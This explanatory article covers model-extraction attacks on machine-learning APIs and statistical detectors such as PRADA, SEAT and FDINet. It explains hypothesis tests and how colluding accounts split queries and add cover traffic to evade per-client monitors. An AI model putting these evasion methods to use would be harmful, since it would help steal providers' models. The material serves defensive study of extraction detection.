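# Distributed model extraction and the use of two-sample tests to detect colluding clients

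## Model extraction, query monitoring and the basics of hypothesis testing

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model, or some of its abilities, only by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. Companies sell access to their models through an API, an interface that takes a query from a customer's program and returns an answer, but keep the models' parameters and training data private. Each query and its answer form a labelled example, so a customer who saves enough of them can train a second model to behave like the first. Researchers call the queried model the victim model and the copy the surrogate model.

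Providers try to detect extraction in progress by monitoring the queries that each client (an account or API key) sends. A per-client detector, which examines each client's queries separately, can miss an attack in which one party opens many accounts and gives each a small share of the work. These accounts are called colluding clients. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINET*, proposed to find them with a two-sample test, a statistical procedure for judging whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution or have the same mean. If two supposedly unrelated clients send queries that appear to come from the same distribution, one party may control both. How strongly the test result supports that conclusion depends on how attackers choose their queries and on what a statistical test can establish.

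### From answers to a copy

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, described an attacker who uses as few queries as possible to build a model that agrees with the victim on nearly all inputs. Their simplest case needs no training, only algebra. A logistic regression takes an input $x$ with $d$ features and returns the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}},$$

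where the $d$ weights $w$ and the constant $\beta$ are the secret. Rearranged, this is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x+\beta$, a linear equation in the unknowns. Each query supplies one such equation, so $d+1$ random queries will almost always pin down all $d+1$ numbers. For a model with two features, that means three queries.

Tramèr and colleagues showed that the attack works on commercial services by training models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML and extracting them through the public interface. Extracting a logistic regression for digits from Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds. A decision tree on BigML required a search method instead of the algebra and took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. Both copies matched their originals on every input tested. When the services returned only the predicted class, without probabilities, extraction still worked but needed up to 100 times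 as many queries. An attacker may simply want to avoid paying per query. Tramèr and colleagues also considered attackers who want to learn about private training data or study a copy of a spam filter before trying to get past it.

This kind of equation-solving does not work on large neural networks. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, tried it on complex image classifiers and got copies that performed no better than chance. They succeeded with ordinary training, in which they sent images to the victim model, stored each image with the model's prediction, and fit a new network to the pairs. They made a reasonable copy of an image-analysis API this way for as little as $30.

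The success of an extraction attack depends heavily on the choice of queries. In *ACTIVETHIEF* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), the attacker chooses them in rounds. The attacker sends a random starting batch from a public collection of images, trains a surrogate on the answers, and runs the surrogate over the rest of the collection. The next batch consists of the images expected to be most informative, for instance those on which the surrogate is least certain. With 30,000 queries chosen by the paper's best selection rule, the surrogate agreed with a classifier of handwritten digits on 98.18% of test images. With 100,000 queries of random noise, agreement was 20.56%. Noise fails because the victim hardly ever gives it certain labels, so the surrogate never learns them. An attacker therefore has good reason to select queries carefully, and that selection might leave a pattern in the provider's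 logs.

For language models, the same procedure is usually called distillation. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, describes it as collecting the model's answers to many well-chosen prompts and training a smaller model to imitate them. Attackers often want less than a full copy, perhaps only the victim's skill at mathematics or code. Khilar therefore measured success by how many points a small model gained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, whereas Pal and colleagues had counted how often the surrogate and victim agreed.

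### Where the queries come from

Yao and colleagues sorted extraction attacks by the source of their queries and tested two attacks from each of three families.

In the family that uses natural data, the attacker sends existing images or text unchanged. To copy a classifier of bird species, for example, an attacker downloads ordinary photographs, many of which show no bird, and records which species the victim assigns to each. Orekondy and colleagues found that their Knockoff attack produced a good copy using random images from a quite different distribution than the victim's training data. The attacker need not even know what the victim's output classes mean, as *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) points out in a re-examination of Knockoff that drew its queries from ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. Yao and colleagues tested Knockoff and another attack from this family,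 Pal and colleagues' ActiveThief, with data closer to the victim's task. Against a traffic-sign classifier, they used photographs from a second traffic-sign collection.

Other attackers start with a few relevant examples and make more by altering them slightly. The original method is Jacobian-based augmentation (JBA), introduced in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016). To attack a classifier of handwritten digits, for example, the attacker starts with ten images of each digit, asks the victim for their labels and trains a rough surrogate. The attacker then computes the derivative of the surrogate's output with respect to each pixel, shifts the pixel by a small fixed amount according to the derivative's sign, sends the altered images to the victim, and trains again on the enlarged set. Every round doubles the collection, so six rounds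 turn 100 images into 6,400. The altered images trace out the decision boundary between inputs that get one label and inputs that get another. Papernot and colleagues wanted to find this boundary so that they could craft inputs the victim would misclassify, not to maximise the surrogate's accuracy. T-RND, the second attack of this type in Yao and colleagues' tests, is a variant that uses randomly chosen directions.

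An attacker with no data can create it with a generator, a neural network that outputs images. Suppose the generator produces a pattern of pixels that the victim labels "stop sign" and the surrogate labels "yield". The surrogate can learn from that pattern, so the attacker tunes the generator to produce more like it. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on a defence, mentions both this disagreement between the two models and the confidence of the prediction as things to maximise. According to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), generator-based attacks such as DFME (data-free model extraction) need millions of queries, while Knockoff needs thousands. Yao and colleagues used two synthetic attacks, DFME and DaST (data-free substitute training).

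These attacks do not work equally well, which matters when judging a detector meant to catch them. Yao and colleagues measured how often the right class was among the surrogate's top three predictions on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. It was there about 97% of the time for Knockoff and for DFME, 55% for JBA and 35% for DaST. Picking three classes at random would include the right one 30% of the time, so the DaST surrogate copied very little of the original model, and a provider gains little from stopping that attack.

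Extraction queries to language models mostly resemble the natural-data family. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) lists published attacks that use Wikipedia-like text, prompts from a reading-comprehension benchmark and questions about medicine. An honest customer could send any one of these queries, so any trace of an attack would be in the distribution of many queries.

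### What each side sees

The attacker sees their own queries and the answers to them. On an image service, an answer may be a full list of class probabilities or only the winning label. Returning only labels makes extraction less effective but offers little protection. With 10,000 queries against a CIFAR-10 classifier, Pal and colleagues reached 77% agreement with the victim model from probabilities and 64% from labels alone. The attacker cannot see the victim's parameters, architecture or training data, but knows the format of inputs and outputs because the API is public. The attacker can also choose each new query based on earlier answers.

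The provider sees every query from every client. Yao and colleagues assume that the provider can also read the victim model's internal features for each query, and that it has the original training data for comparison. Liu and colleagues assume only that it has an embedding of each query (a numerical representation of its meaning) and a store of past ordinary traffic. In all of this work, the provider does not know how the attacker picks queries and is not told which clients are working together.

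In practice, providers have other clues to that last point, such as network addresses, payment details and device data. Khilar's study assumes that a determined attacker has scrubbed these, leaving only the queries. This makes the problem harder, so a provider with usable metadata is better off than the experiments suggest.

One party may use many accounts because each gets its own rate limit and the others keep working if the provider blocks one. Most importantly, splitting the queries makes each account look ordinary. In Khilar's main simulations, 50 accounts shared about 1,640 queries a week, or roughly 33 each, with each account's volume matched to that of a typical user. Using several accounts does not prove wrongdoing, though, because a company's scripts may innocently send similar prompts from more than one.

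Khilar cites a 2026 Anthropic report of distillation through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A joint US government advisory from the same year described industrial-scale campaigns that switch automatically to another route of access.

### Comparing two clients

Suppose a provider gives every query a score that increases with its distance from the victim model's typical training data. In an invented example, client A sends five queries with scores 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and client B sends five with scores 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The mean score is 5 for A and 6 for B. Do the two clients draw their queries from sources with different average scores, or is the one-point gap due to chance?

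A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, written $H_0$, which is rejected only if the data count strongly against it. Here the null hypothesis is that the two underlying means are equal, $\mu_A=\mu_B$, and the alternative hypothesis is that they differ, $\mu_A\neq\mu_B$. Both hypotheses are about the sources from which the clients draw, and the ten scores are only a sample from those sources.

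The next step is to compare the observed gap with the gap that chance would typically produce. Each client's scores have a sample variance of 2.5, and the standard two-sample $t$ statistic is

$$t=\frac{\bar{x}_B-\bar{x}_A}{s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}}}=\frac{6-5}{\sqrt{2.5}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{5}+\frac{1}{5}}}=1,$$

where $s$ is the pooled standard deviation and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of queries. The gap is exactly as large as its own typical random error, which is not impressive.

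The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of data at least as extreme as those observed. For $t=1$ with five scores a side, it is about 0.35. If A and B had the same mean, a gap of one point or more, in either direction, would turn up in about 35 comparisons out of 100. This calculation assumes that the scores are independent and roughly normally distributed, with equal spread. Because it also assumes that the null hypothesis is true, the result is not a 35% probability that the null hypothesis is true, although people often read it that way.

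Before looking at the data, the tester fixes a significance level, usually 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below that level. Here the p-value of 0.35 is well above 0.05, so the tester does not reject the null hypothesis.

Such a test can go wrong in two ways. A type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, and a type II error is failing to reject a false one. The significance level is the rate at which the test rejects true nulls when its assumptions hold, so at a level of 0.05 it rejects one true null in twenty. Power is the probability of rejecting a false null. A stricter significance level reduces type I errors but, with the same data, also reduces power.

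Who is harmed by a type I or type II error depends on the null hypothesis. For Liu and colleagues, the null is that a batch of traffic contains only ordinary queries, so a type I error is a false alarm and a type II error is a missed extraction campaign. They define the provider's task as maximizing power while keeping the false-alarm probability at or below a level $\alpha$. Yao and colleagues test pairs of clients, with the null that the two means are equal. A type I error in their test therefore means declaring two colluders unrelated, and they read a p-value above 0.05 as a sign of collusion.

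### What sample size does

Power depends heavily on the amount of data. In the table, the means stay at 5 and 6 and the variance at 2.5, while the number of queries grows. The last column gives the probability of rejection at the 0.05 level if the true gap is one point and the true variance is 2.5.

| Queries per client | t | p-value | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 14% |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.053 | 50% |
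| 50 | 3.2 | 0.002 | 88% |

The gap between the clients is the same in every row. With five queries per client, the test gives no evidence of a difference. With twenty, it narrowly fails to reject the null hypothesis, and with fifty it clearly rejects it.

**Failing to reject a null hypothesis does not prove it.** With five queries per client, a test of two clients whose true means differ by one point will miss the difference about 86 times in 100. A high p-value is therefore likely whether or not the clients differ, so it gives the provider little evidence either way. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from B's mean being 1.3 points below A's to its being 3.3 points above, a range that includes both zero and differences larger than the one observed.

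Very large samples cause the opposite problem. If each client sends 50,000 queries, the typical random error of the gap shrinks to 0.01, and a difference of 0.02 points gives a p-value just under 0.05. Few pairs of clients will have underlying means that close, and even two colluders may not if they received slightly different portions of one query pool. The test assesses whether the means are exactly equal, but a provider usually wants to know whether they are close enough to be suspicious, which requires judging the size of the gap as well as its p-value.

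All of this assumes independent observations, and query logs contain fewer of those than their length suggests. A hundred near-copies of one prompt carry about as much information as a single prompt. Khilar ran into this problem when estimating a false-alarm rate. One set of tests produced no false alarms in 960 windows of traffic, which would put the true rate below roughly 0.3% if the windows were independent. But the windows came from only 24 different weeks, and windows from the same week share users and popular topics. Counting weeks instead of windows raises the upper bound to about 12%, because a monitor that raised a false alarm in 12% of weeks would still raise none in 24 weeks about one time in twenty.

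## Why dividing the queries defeats per-client detectors, and what pooling restores

Most extraction detectors log each client's queries and run a statistical test on the log once it is long enough. But the attacker decides how many queries go into each log. These detectors assume that an attack comes from one isolated identity, which *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) calls the single-client assumption. The paper tests this assumption on PRADA, which it describes as the best-known detector of this type.

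### How PRADA judges a client

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) examined the distances between a client's queries rather than judging whether any single query is malicious. They reasoned that ordinary queries arrive in a natural and consistent way, so the distances between them should roughly follow a normal distribution, as distances between random points in a bounded space do. Attacks such as JBA break this pattern because each altered image lies a fixed step away from the image it came from, so the same few distances recur.

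For each new query, PRADA records the smallest distance to the same client's earlier queries that the victim model assigned to the same class. For images, this is the Euclidean distance over all pixels. To save time and memory, PRADA compares the query only with a reference set drawn from those earlier queries. The new query joins the set if its smallest distance is greater than the mean minus one standard deviation of the distances recorded for the set's members. Near-copies stay out of the set, but their distances still go into the test.

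The test begins once a client has more than 100 recorded distances, and PRADA repeats it after every further query. It discards distances more than three standard deviations from the mean and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic on the rest:

$$W=\frac{(a_1d_1+a_2d_2+\dots+a_nd_n)^2}{(d_1-\bar{d})^2+(d_2-\bar{d})^2+\dots+(d_n-\bar{d})^2}.$$

Here $d_1,\dots,d_n$ are the distances sorted from smallest to largest, $\bar{d}$ is their mean, and the constants $a_i$ are derived from the expected values of a sorted sample from a normal distribution. $W$ is at most 1, and a low value means that the distances are far from normal. PRADA raises an alarm when $W$ falls below a threshold $\delta$ set by the provider. The null hypothesis is that the distances are normal, but PRADA uses the fixed threshold instead of computing a p-value, which matters when samples are small.

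This method can detect a lone attacker very quickly. On a classifier of handwritten digits, with $\delta=0.96$, PRADA detected the JBA attack after 120 queries and T-RND after 130, with no false alarms. Both attacks opened with 100 unaltered images, so the alarms came within 30 queries of the first altered one. Detection was harder on traffic signs, where PRADA missed T-RND altogether at $\delta=0.90$ because the attack's large steps happened to produce distances that looked natural. With $\delta$ raised to 0.94, PRADA caught T-RND after 440 queries, but it also raised many false alarms on harmless traffic, the series of photographs that a car takes as it approaches a sign.

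Juuti and colleagues counted false alarms per block of 50 benign queries and reported a rate of 0.6% for the traffic-sign model at $\delta=0.90$. Their simulated clients each sent 6,000 queries, or 120 blocks, which gives an average of about 0.7 flagged blocks per client. The share of benign clients flagged at least once could therefore be far higher than 0.6%.

PRADA also has a weakness unrelated to the number of clients. An attacker who sends unaltered photographs leaves no spikes in the distances, and *D-ADD* reports that PRADA is insensitive to both Knockoff and the generator-based DFME. A lone Knockoff attacker may therefore not need to divide the queries.

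### Other rules for single accounts

*SEAT* (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) measures how similar queries are by comparing their embeddings from a neural network trained for this purpose. It relies on the fact that extraction queries often differ from benign ones "in their similarity structure" (*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, 2025). It classifies an account as an attacker if that account accumulates too many similar queries.

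*Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) presents VarDetect, a detector built by several of the researchers who had developed the ActiveThief attack. VarDetect compares an account's most recent queries with the victim's training data and raises an alarm if the two distributions are too far apart. The paper defines a user as a single account, and in its experiments monitoring starts only when the account has filled a buffer of 100 queries. The detector waits because honest customers occasionally send odd queries, and an alarm for each would overwhelm the provider's security team.

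Ordinary rate limits rest on the same assumption. Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2024) point out in *CLUES* that limiting each user's queries does little against thieves who train one copy of the model together.

### What a client's log loses

Suppose an attack needs $K$ queries and a detector needs at least $n$ from a client before it computes anything. If $N$ clients share the queries equally, each sends $K/N$. Whenever $K/N$ is smaller than $n$, the detector never runs, so its power against the attack is zero at any threshold. Juuti and colleagues acknowledged when they introduced PRADA that an attacker with enough clients can circumvent it.

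Lowering the minimum sample size would lead to either false alarms or missed attacks. Suppose a client's distances really are normal and the threshold is $\delta=0.90$. By the standard approximation to the distribution of $W$, a sample of 50 such distances falls below the threshold about once in 2,000 tries, but a sample of seven does so about once in three, because small samples often look lopsided by chance. A provider that kept the threshold would therefore flag about a third of its light users. If it lowered $\delta$ far enough to spare them, only very extreme samples would raise an alarm, and most attacks would go undetected.

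PRADA and SEAT also lose most of the comparisons between queries that they depend on. A set of 2,500 queries contains about 3.1 million pairs. If 400 clients send six or seven queries each, only 6,600 of those pairs, about 0.2%, have both queries in the same client's log. An altered image and its original will usually be in different logs, where a per-client detector never compares them, so even a perfect test on seven queries would have little to detect.

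VarDetect is less vulnerable to splitting because it compares queries with training data that the provider already holds, so each query provides the same evidence whichever account sends it. Splitting only reduces the number of queries in each sample, and the provider could recover everything it lost by merging the colluders' logs.

Dividing the queries does not reduce the quality of the attacker's data. The victim model gives the same answers whether the queries come from one account or 400, and the attacker can train on all the answers together.

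### One attack, 400 clients

Schwarzer and colleagues measured the effect of splitting queries among clients, using a classifier with 98.4% accuracy on handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. The attack used altered images, the kind PRADA detects best, and was limited to 2,500 queries. PRADA ran with $\delta=0.90$ and a minimum of 50 queries per client. This was half the original minimum, which should have made it harder for clients to stay below it.

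They scored the alarms query by query. Precision is the share of flagged queries that belong to the attack, and recall is the share of attack queries that the detector flags. The F1 score, $F_1=2PR/(P+R)$, combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ and is low whenever either is low.

| Scenario | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client, tested separately | 100% | 46.2% | 63.2% |
| 400 clients, each tested separately | undefined | 0% | 0% |
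| 400 clients, all queries pooled | 100% | 83.1% | 90.8% |
| 400 clients, pooled, with 99% cover queries | 1.0% | 99.3% | 2.0% |

PRADA, the baseline, is better than its F1 score suggests. Its recall of 46.2% means that it raised no alarm for more than half of the attack queries, but a provider that blocks a client at the first alarm needs only one. Juuti and colleagues had sensibly reported the number of queries made before that alarm. Recall and F1 do not show how much of the model had leaked by then.

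With 400 clients, each sent six or seven queries. None came near the minimum of 50, so PRADA never tested any of them, and precision is undefined because there were no alarms. The experiment was hardly needed to show this, since 2,500 queries divided among more than 50 clients average fewer than 50 each. The result follows from the minimum alone, which makes it a stronger finding, because it would be the same for any other dataset, any other attack and any other detector with such a minimum.

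### Pooling every client's queries

A provider can respond by pooling the queries from all clients. Schwarzer and colleagues built a version of PRADA that treats all incoming queries as coming from one client. The pooled log passes the minimum quickly and reunites the altered images with their originals, and the F1 score rises to 90.8%.

Pooling raised recall to 83.1%, which is puzzling because it should only have brought recall back to about 46%. The 400 clients took turns, so the pooled stream should contain the same kind of attack, in the same order, as the stream from a single client. The pooled version may differ from the original in some other way, or results may vary a lot between runs. Schwarzer and colleagues describe the version only as customised and give one figure per scenario. Their result is good evidence that pooling makes a divided attack detectable again, though only weak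 evidence of how reliably it does so.

The pooling result also depends on what other queries were in the pool. An example set-up in the paper has 500 ordinary queries before the attack begins. If the pooling experiment used a similar set-up, the attack made up most of the traffic, whereas even a large attack would be a small part of a commercial provider's traffic.

The last scenario comes closer to that situation. The attacker adds cover queries, which are ordinary queries meant to make the traffic look benign, until they make up 99% of the stream. This requires sending a hundred times as many queries. Recall is then 99.3% and precision is 1.0%.

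The pooled version of PRADA produced these two numbers by flagging almost every query. If 2,500 attack queries are 1% of the stream, the stream has 250,000 queries, and a detector that flagged every query would have 100% recall and 1% precision. Despite the pooled version's high recall, its alarms therefore carried almost no information about which queries belonged to the attack.

Schwarzer and colleagues had predicted a different failure, arguing theoretically that cover queries make the pooled traffic look normal, so that the test can no longer reject the null hypothesis. In the experiment, the test seems to have rejected it nearly all the time. This is odd, because Juuti and colleagues had seen no false alarms from ordinary digit images even at the stricter threshold of 0.96. Repetition may be part of the explanation. MNIST has only 70,000 images, so if the 247,500 cover queries came from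 it, most of them were exact repeats of earlier queries. Repeats can produce a cluster of zero distances, which a normal distribution would not have. If this guess is right, the result may reflect the small image collection more than cover queries in general.

In the attack Schwarzer and colleagues describe, the attacker's own clients send the cover queries. The paper does not state how it scored alarms triggered by these queries, but such alarms almost certainly counted as false, even though the attacker controlled the accounts. A recall of 99.3% amounts to about 2,480 correct alarms. For these to be only 1% of all alarms, there must have been roughly 246,000 false ones, and only the cover queries were numerous enough to trigger that many.

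A provider that wants to suspend accounts would instead count an alarm on any of the 400 accounts as correct, whether or not the query was useful to the attacker. By that standard, the precision in this run could be close to 100%.

Rescoring does not make the pooled detector usable, however, because $W$ is a property of the whole pool. When it drops, the provider learns that something in the combined traffic is unusual but not which account is responsible. If honest customers had been sending queries at the same time, the detector would presumably have flagged theirs just as often. Those flags would have been genuine false alarms, and Schwarzer and colleagues' conclusion that such a system is unusable in practice would stand.

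Honest customers' queries also dilute the attack. An ordinary query has the same effect on the pooled statistic whether it comes from a colluder or an honest customer, so a provider whose traffic is 99% legitimate would face a mixture much like that of the last scenario even if the colluders sent no cover queries. Another statistic, such as maximum mean discrepancy, might work better on a mixed pool, but an alarm would still apply to the pool as a whole. The provider gets the full benefit of pooling only when the pool contains the colluders and few other clients.

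### Estimating what a group has learned

Nearly a decade earlier, in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017) had instead measured how much of the model a client, or a group of clients, could reconstruct from the answers received so far. They expressed this as a percentage called the extraction status. It does not require the queries to look strange, so in principle it also applies to an attacker who sends natural data.

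They worked with decision trees, which sort an input through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a leaf, where the tree assigns a class. In one version of the method, the provider plays the attacker's part. It trains its own decision tree on a client's queries and answers, then checks how well that tree separates the classes in a validation set $S$. The yardstick is entropy, which is zero if all examples belong to one class and largest if the classes are equally mixed. A tree $T$ divides $S$ into subsets $S_l$, one for each leaf $l$, and its information gain is the resulting drop in entropy:

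$$IG(S,T)=H(S)-\sum_{l}\frac{|S_l|}{|S|}\,H(S_l).$$

The extraction status is the information gain of the tree trained on the client's data, as a percentage of the information gain of the victim's own tree.

In an invented example, a validation set has 50 approved and 50 rejected loan applications. Its entropy is 1 bit, and a victim model that separates the two classes perfectly gains the full bit. The tree trained on a client's queries has two leaves, one with 45 approvals and 5 rejections and the other with the reverse. Each leaf has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the tree gains 0.53 bits and the extraction status is 53%. The same tree classifies 90% of the applications correctly, so a client with an extraction status of about 50% can already have a fairly useful copy.

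The other version trains no trees, which saves computation when there are many clients. Each leaf of the victim's tree covers a box-shaped region of the input space. For each client, the provider stores only the lowest and highest value of every feature among the queries that fall in each leaf, and these limits define a smaller box inside the leaf's region. For each class, the provider adds up the volumes of the client's boxes and divides by the total volume that the victim's tree assigns to that class. It then averages these fractions, weighting each class by how common it is.

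Both versions work on groups, because the provider can merge the queries or the boxes of several clients before it computes the status. Merging can reveal far more than the separate figures do. For example, suppose a leaf covers values from 0 to 10 on a single feature, and one client has sent queries between 1 and 3 and another between 7 and 9. Each has covered 20% of the leaf. But because a leaf's region has no gaps, two colluders who share their results can infer that everything from 1 to 9, or 80% of the leaf, gets the same answer.

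Kesarwani and colleagues tested this on decision trees hosted by BigML, with ten users running the tree-extraction attack of Tramèr and colleagues at the same time. In one test, after 1,000 queries from each user, the extraction status was 28% for a single user, 51% for three colluders and 69% for five. A warning set at 50% would have missed every user individually but caught the group of three. Five colluders sent five times as many queries as one user but learned only about two and a half times as much, presumably because their queries overlapped.

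The method is limited to decision trees, and Kesarwani and colleagues left neural networks to future work. Yao and colleagues object that local copies of the model use a lot of memory and that the monitor may raise many false alarms. Juuti and colleagues likewise object that nobody had measured the false-alarm rate, and that a legitimate client may have good reasons to explore a large part of the input space.

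Its main difficulty, though, is choosing the group. To find the five users who jointly know most, a provider could try every possible five, but there are 252 combinations with ten users and about $8\times10^{17}$ with 10,000. Kesarwani and colleagues therefore use a greedy search, which starts with the user who knows most and repeatedly adds whoever increases the group's knowledge most. This makes the computation feasible, though it may miss the best combination.

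Even an exhaustive search would find only the users whose combined queries reveal the most about the model, and those users may not be working together. Five hospitals that send different kinds of patient records to the same diagnostic model may together cover much of its input space, so the search could select them ahead of five colluders who had only just started querying. The experiment could not have shown this problem because all ten of its users were attackers.

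This may be why Yao and colleagues mark all ten earlier defences in their comparison as failing to cover distributed attacks, including the monitor of Kesarwani and colleagues. That monitor has an explicit calculation for colluding users, so the mark seems harsh, but the calculation takes the group as given or picks it by how much its members know. Once a provider has identified the right accounts, it can merge their logs and then run PRADA on the result or estimate what the group has learned. But it first needs evidence from the queries themselves that those accounts belong together.

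## Turning queries into comparable numbers with the Feature Distortion Index

To judge whether several accounts belong together, a provider has to compare queries that look different. Colluders who divide a pool of photographs send different pictures, so one account may send a truck and another a frog. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, and the distance between two such lists mostly reflects colour and position. Shifting a truck a few pixels to the left can change that distance considerably, even though the source is the same. Text has a similar problem. Liu and colleagues call direct comparison of raw prompts "brittle", because extraction prompts share their wording and templates with ordinary requests.

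A useful representation has to turn every query into a list of numbers of the same length. It should ignore most of what a picture shows but keep traces of how the sender obtained it, so that queries from one attack get similar numbers and ordinary customers' queries get different ones. Yao and colleagues' system, FDINet, tries to do this with the Feature Distortion Index (FDI), which measures how far a query lies from typical training data inside the victim model.

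### Distances to anchors

A neural network processes an image in successive layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers called features. Yao and colleagues reasoned that the features of attackers' queries should differ from those of the training data, because attackers try a wide range of inputs to learn as much as possible.

The provider first chooses, for each class, $K$ training images that the victim model classifies with high confidence. These images are the anchors. When a query $x$ arrives, the victim assigns it a class $c$, and the provider computes the distance from the query to every anchor of that class at each of $L$ layers:

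$$\mathcal{I}_j^l(x)=\left\lVert F^l(x)-F^l(x_{c,j})\right\rVert_2.$$

Here $F^l$ gives the features at layer $l$, $x_{c,j}$ is the $j$-th anchor of class $c$, and the double bars denote Euclidean distance. The FDI vector joins all the distances and has $K\times L$ entries. For CIFAR-10, FDINet uses 100 anchors per class and five layers, so each query becomes 500 numbers. For the other three datasets, it uses 20 anchors per class, which gives 100 numbers.

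In a toy model with a single layer that outputs two features, the class "airplane" has two anchors, with features $(0,0)$ and $(3,0)$. An ordinary photograph of an airplane has features $(1,0)$, so its distances to the anchors are 1 and 2 and its FDI vector is $(1,2)$. A computer-generated pattern that the model also labels "airplane" has features $(3,4)$. Its distances are $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$ and 4, so its FDI vector is $(5,4)$. The larger distances show that the pattern is unlike a typical airplane.

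A query with features $(3,-4)$ would also get the vector $(5,4)$. The FDI records a query's distance from each anchor but not the direction, so two different attacks could look alike. Real layers output hundreds or thousands of features, too many for 100 distances to determine.

The provider can compare a truck with a frog because each query's distance is measured from the anchors of its own predicted class. But some classes are more varied than others, so an honest customer who sends only frogs may have a different average FDI from one who sends only trucks. Yao and colleagues also assume that high-confidence images lie at the centre of their class, whereas a model may be most confident about unusually clear-cut examples. An attacker who has a few training images can also alter queries to imitate the anchors.

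### From distances to an alarm

FDINet passes each FDI vector to a binary classifier, a small neural network that labels the query as benign or as extraction. The provider trains it using the victim's training images as benign examples and images from an auxiliary collection as stand-ins for extraction queries. This requires no real attack queries, so in principle the classifier can detect attacks the provider has never encountered.

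In practice, the classifier learns to separate the training set from another set of similar images. For three of the four tasks, Yao and colleagues took the auxiliary images from a different part of the same collection that supplied the queries for the Knockoff and ActiveThief attacks. The face task used separate collections. Most of the results for these two attacks therefore show how FDINet performs when the provider has correctly guessed the attacker's source. The same training could also cause FDINet to mistake honest customers for attackers if their photographs come from a different source than the training set.

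A single query is weak evidence, so FDINet scores a batch of $b$ queries:

$$s=\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}C(x_i),$$

where $C(x_i)$ is 1 if the classifier labels query $x_i$ as extraction and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues call $s$ a confidence score, but it is simply the share of queries with the extraction label. If 30 queries out of 50 get that label, the score is 0.6.

The provider computes the mean and standard deviation of this score on held-out benign data and sets the alarm threshold at the mean plus three standard deviations. If benign scores followed a normal distribution, about one benign batch in 740 would exceed it. For batches of 50, the threshold was 0.47 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. These thresholds are high because the classifier mislabels many benign queries. The average score of benign clients reached 34.6% on CIFAR-10 and 44.2% on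 GTSRB. Batch scores can still separate attackers from benign clients because attackers score much higher, averaging 96.1% on GTSRB.

The threshold rose slightly on both datasets, to 0.48 and 0.78, when the batch size increased from 50 to 500 queries. If the queries in a batch were independent, this increase would have cut the standard deviation to about a third and moved the threshold much closer to the mean. Benign batches apparently differ from one another by more than chance, perhaps because they contain different mixes of classes.

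### Single-client results

Yao and colleagues reported these results in 2023–2024. Besides CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, they used CelebA (celebrity faces) and a set of skin-lesion images. Each simulated attacker sent 50,000 queries. The table shows the percentage of attack batches that each detector flagged, first for batches of 50 queries and then for batches of 500. The last column shows the percentage of benign batches flagged.

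| Dataset | Detector | JBA | T-RND | Knockoff | ActiveThief | DFME | DaST | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FDINet | 90 / 91 | 93 / 93 | 80 / 90 | 82 / 92 | 100 / 100 | 98 / 100 | 2–4 / 0 |
| | PRADA | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 39 | 0 / 30 | 0 / 19 | 0 / 36 |
| | SEAT | 9 / 91 | 11 / 90 | 6 / 55 | 5 / 45 | 12 / 75 | 14 / 77 | 0 / 0 |
| GTSRB | FDINet | 90 / 88 | 90 / 87 | 100 / 100 | 96 / 95 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
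| | PRADA | 0 / 97 | 0 / 97 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 16 | 0 / 9 |
| | SEAT | 4 / 74 | 4 / 77 | 8 / 65 | 9 / 55 | 34 / 89 | 43 / 85 | 4 / 4 |
| CelebA | FDINet | 97 / 95 | 97 / 96 | 84 / 93 | 97 / 93 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| | PRADA | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 5 | 0 / 9 | 0 / 6 |
| | SEAT | 6 / 89 | 8 / 79 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 14 / 79 | 19 / 90 | 0 / 0 |
| Skin lesions | FDINet | 93 / 94 | 93 / 94 | 89 / 100 | 90 / 80 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
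| | PRADA | 0 / 98 | 0 / 98 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 26 | 0 / 23 | 0 / 34 | 0 / 1 |
| | SEAT | 10 / 69 | 9 / 73 | 5 / 62 | 6 / 63 | 5 / 81 | 8 / 87 | 0 / 2 |

FDINet's advantage is clearest at 50 queries, but PRADA necessarily scored zero there because 50 is below the minimum sample size in *PRADA*. The comparison at 500 queries is fairer. At that size, PRADA flagged almost every batch of altered images but at most 39% of the batches from any other attack. On CIFAR-10, it also flagged 36% of benign batches in five of the six comparisons. SEAT improved greatly with larger batches, but it missed every batch of natural face images.

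The GTSRB results are less impressive than they look, because most of the attacks failed to copy the model. Only DFME produced a good surrogate, which had the right class among its top three predictions 93% of the time. No other attack's surrogate got above about 40%.

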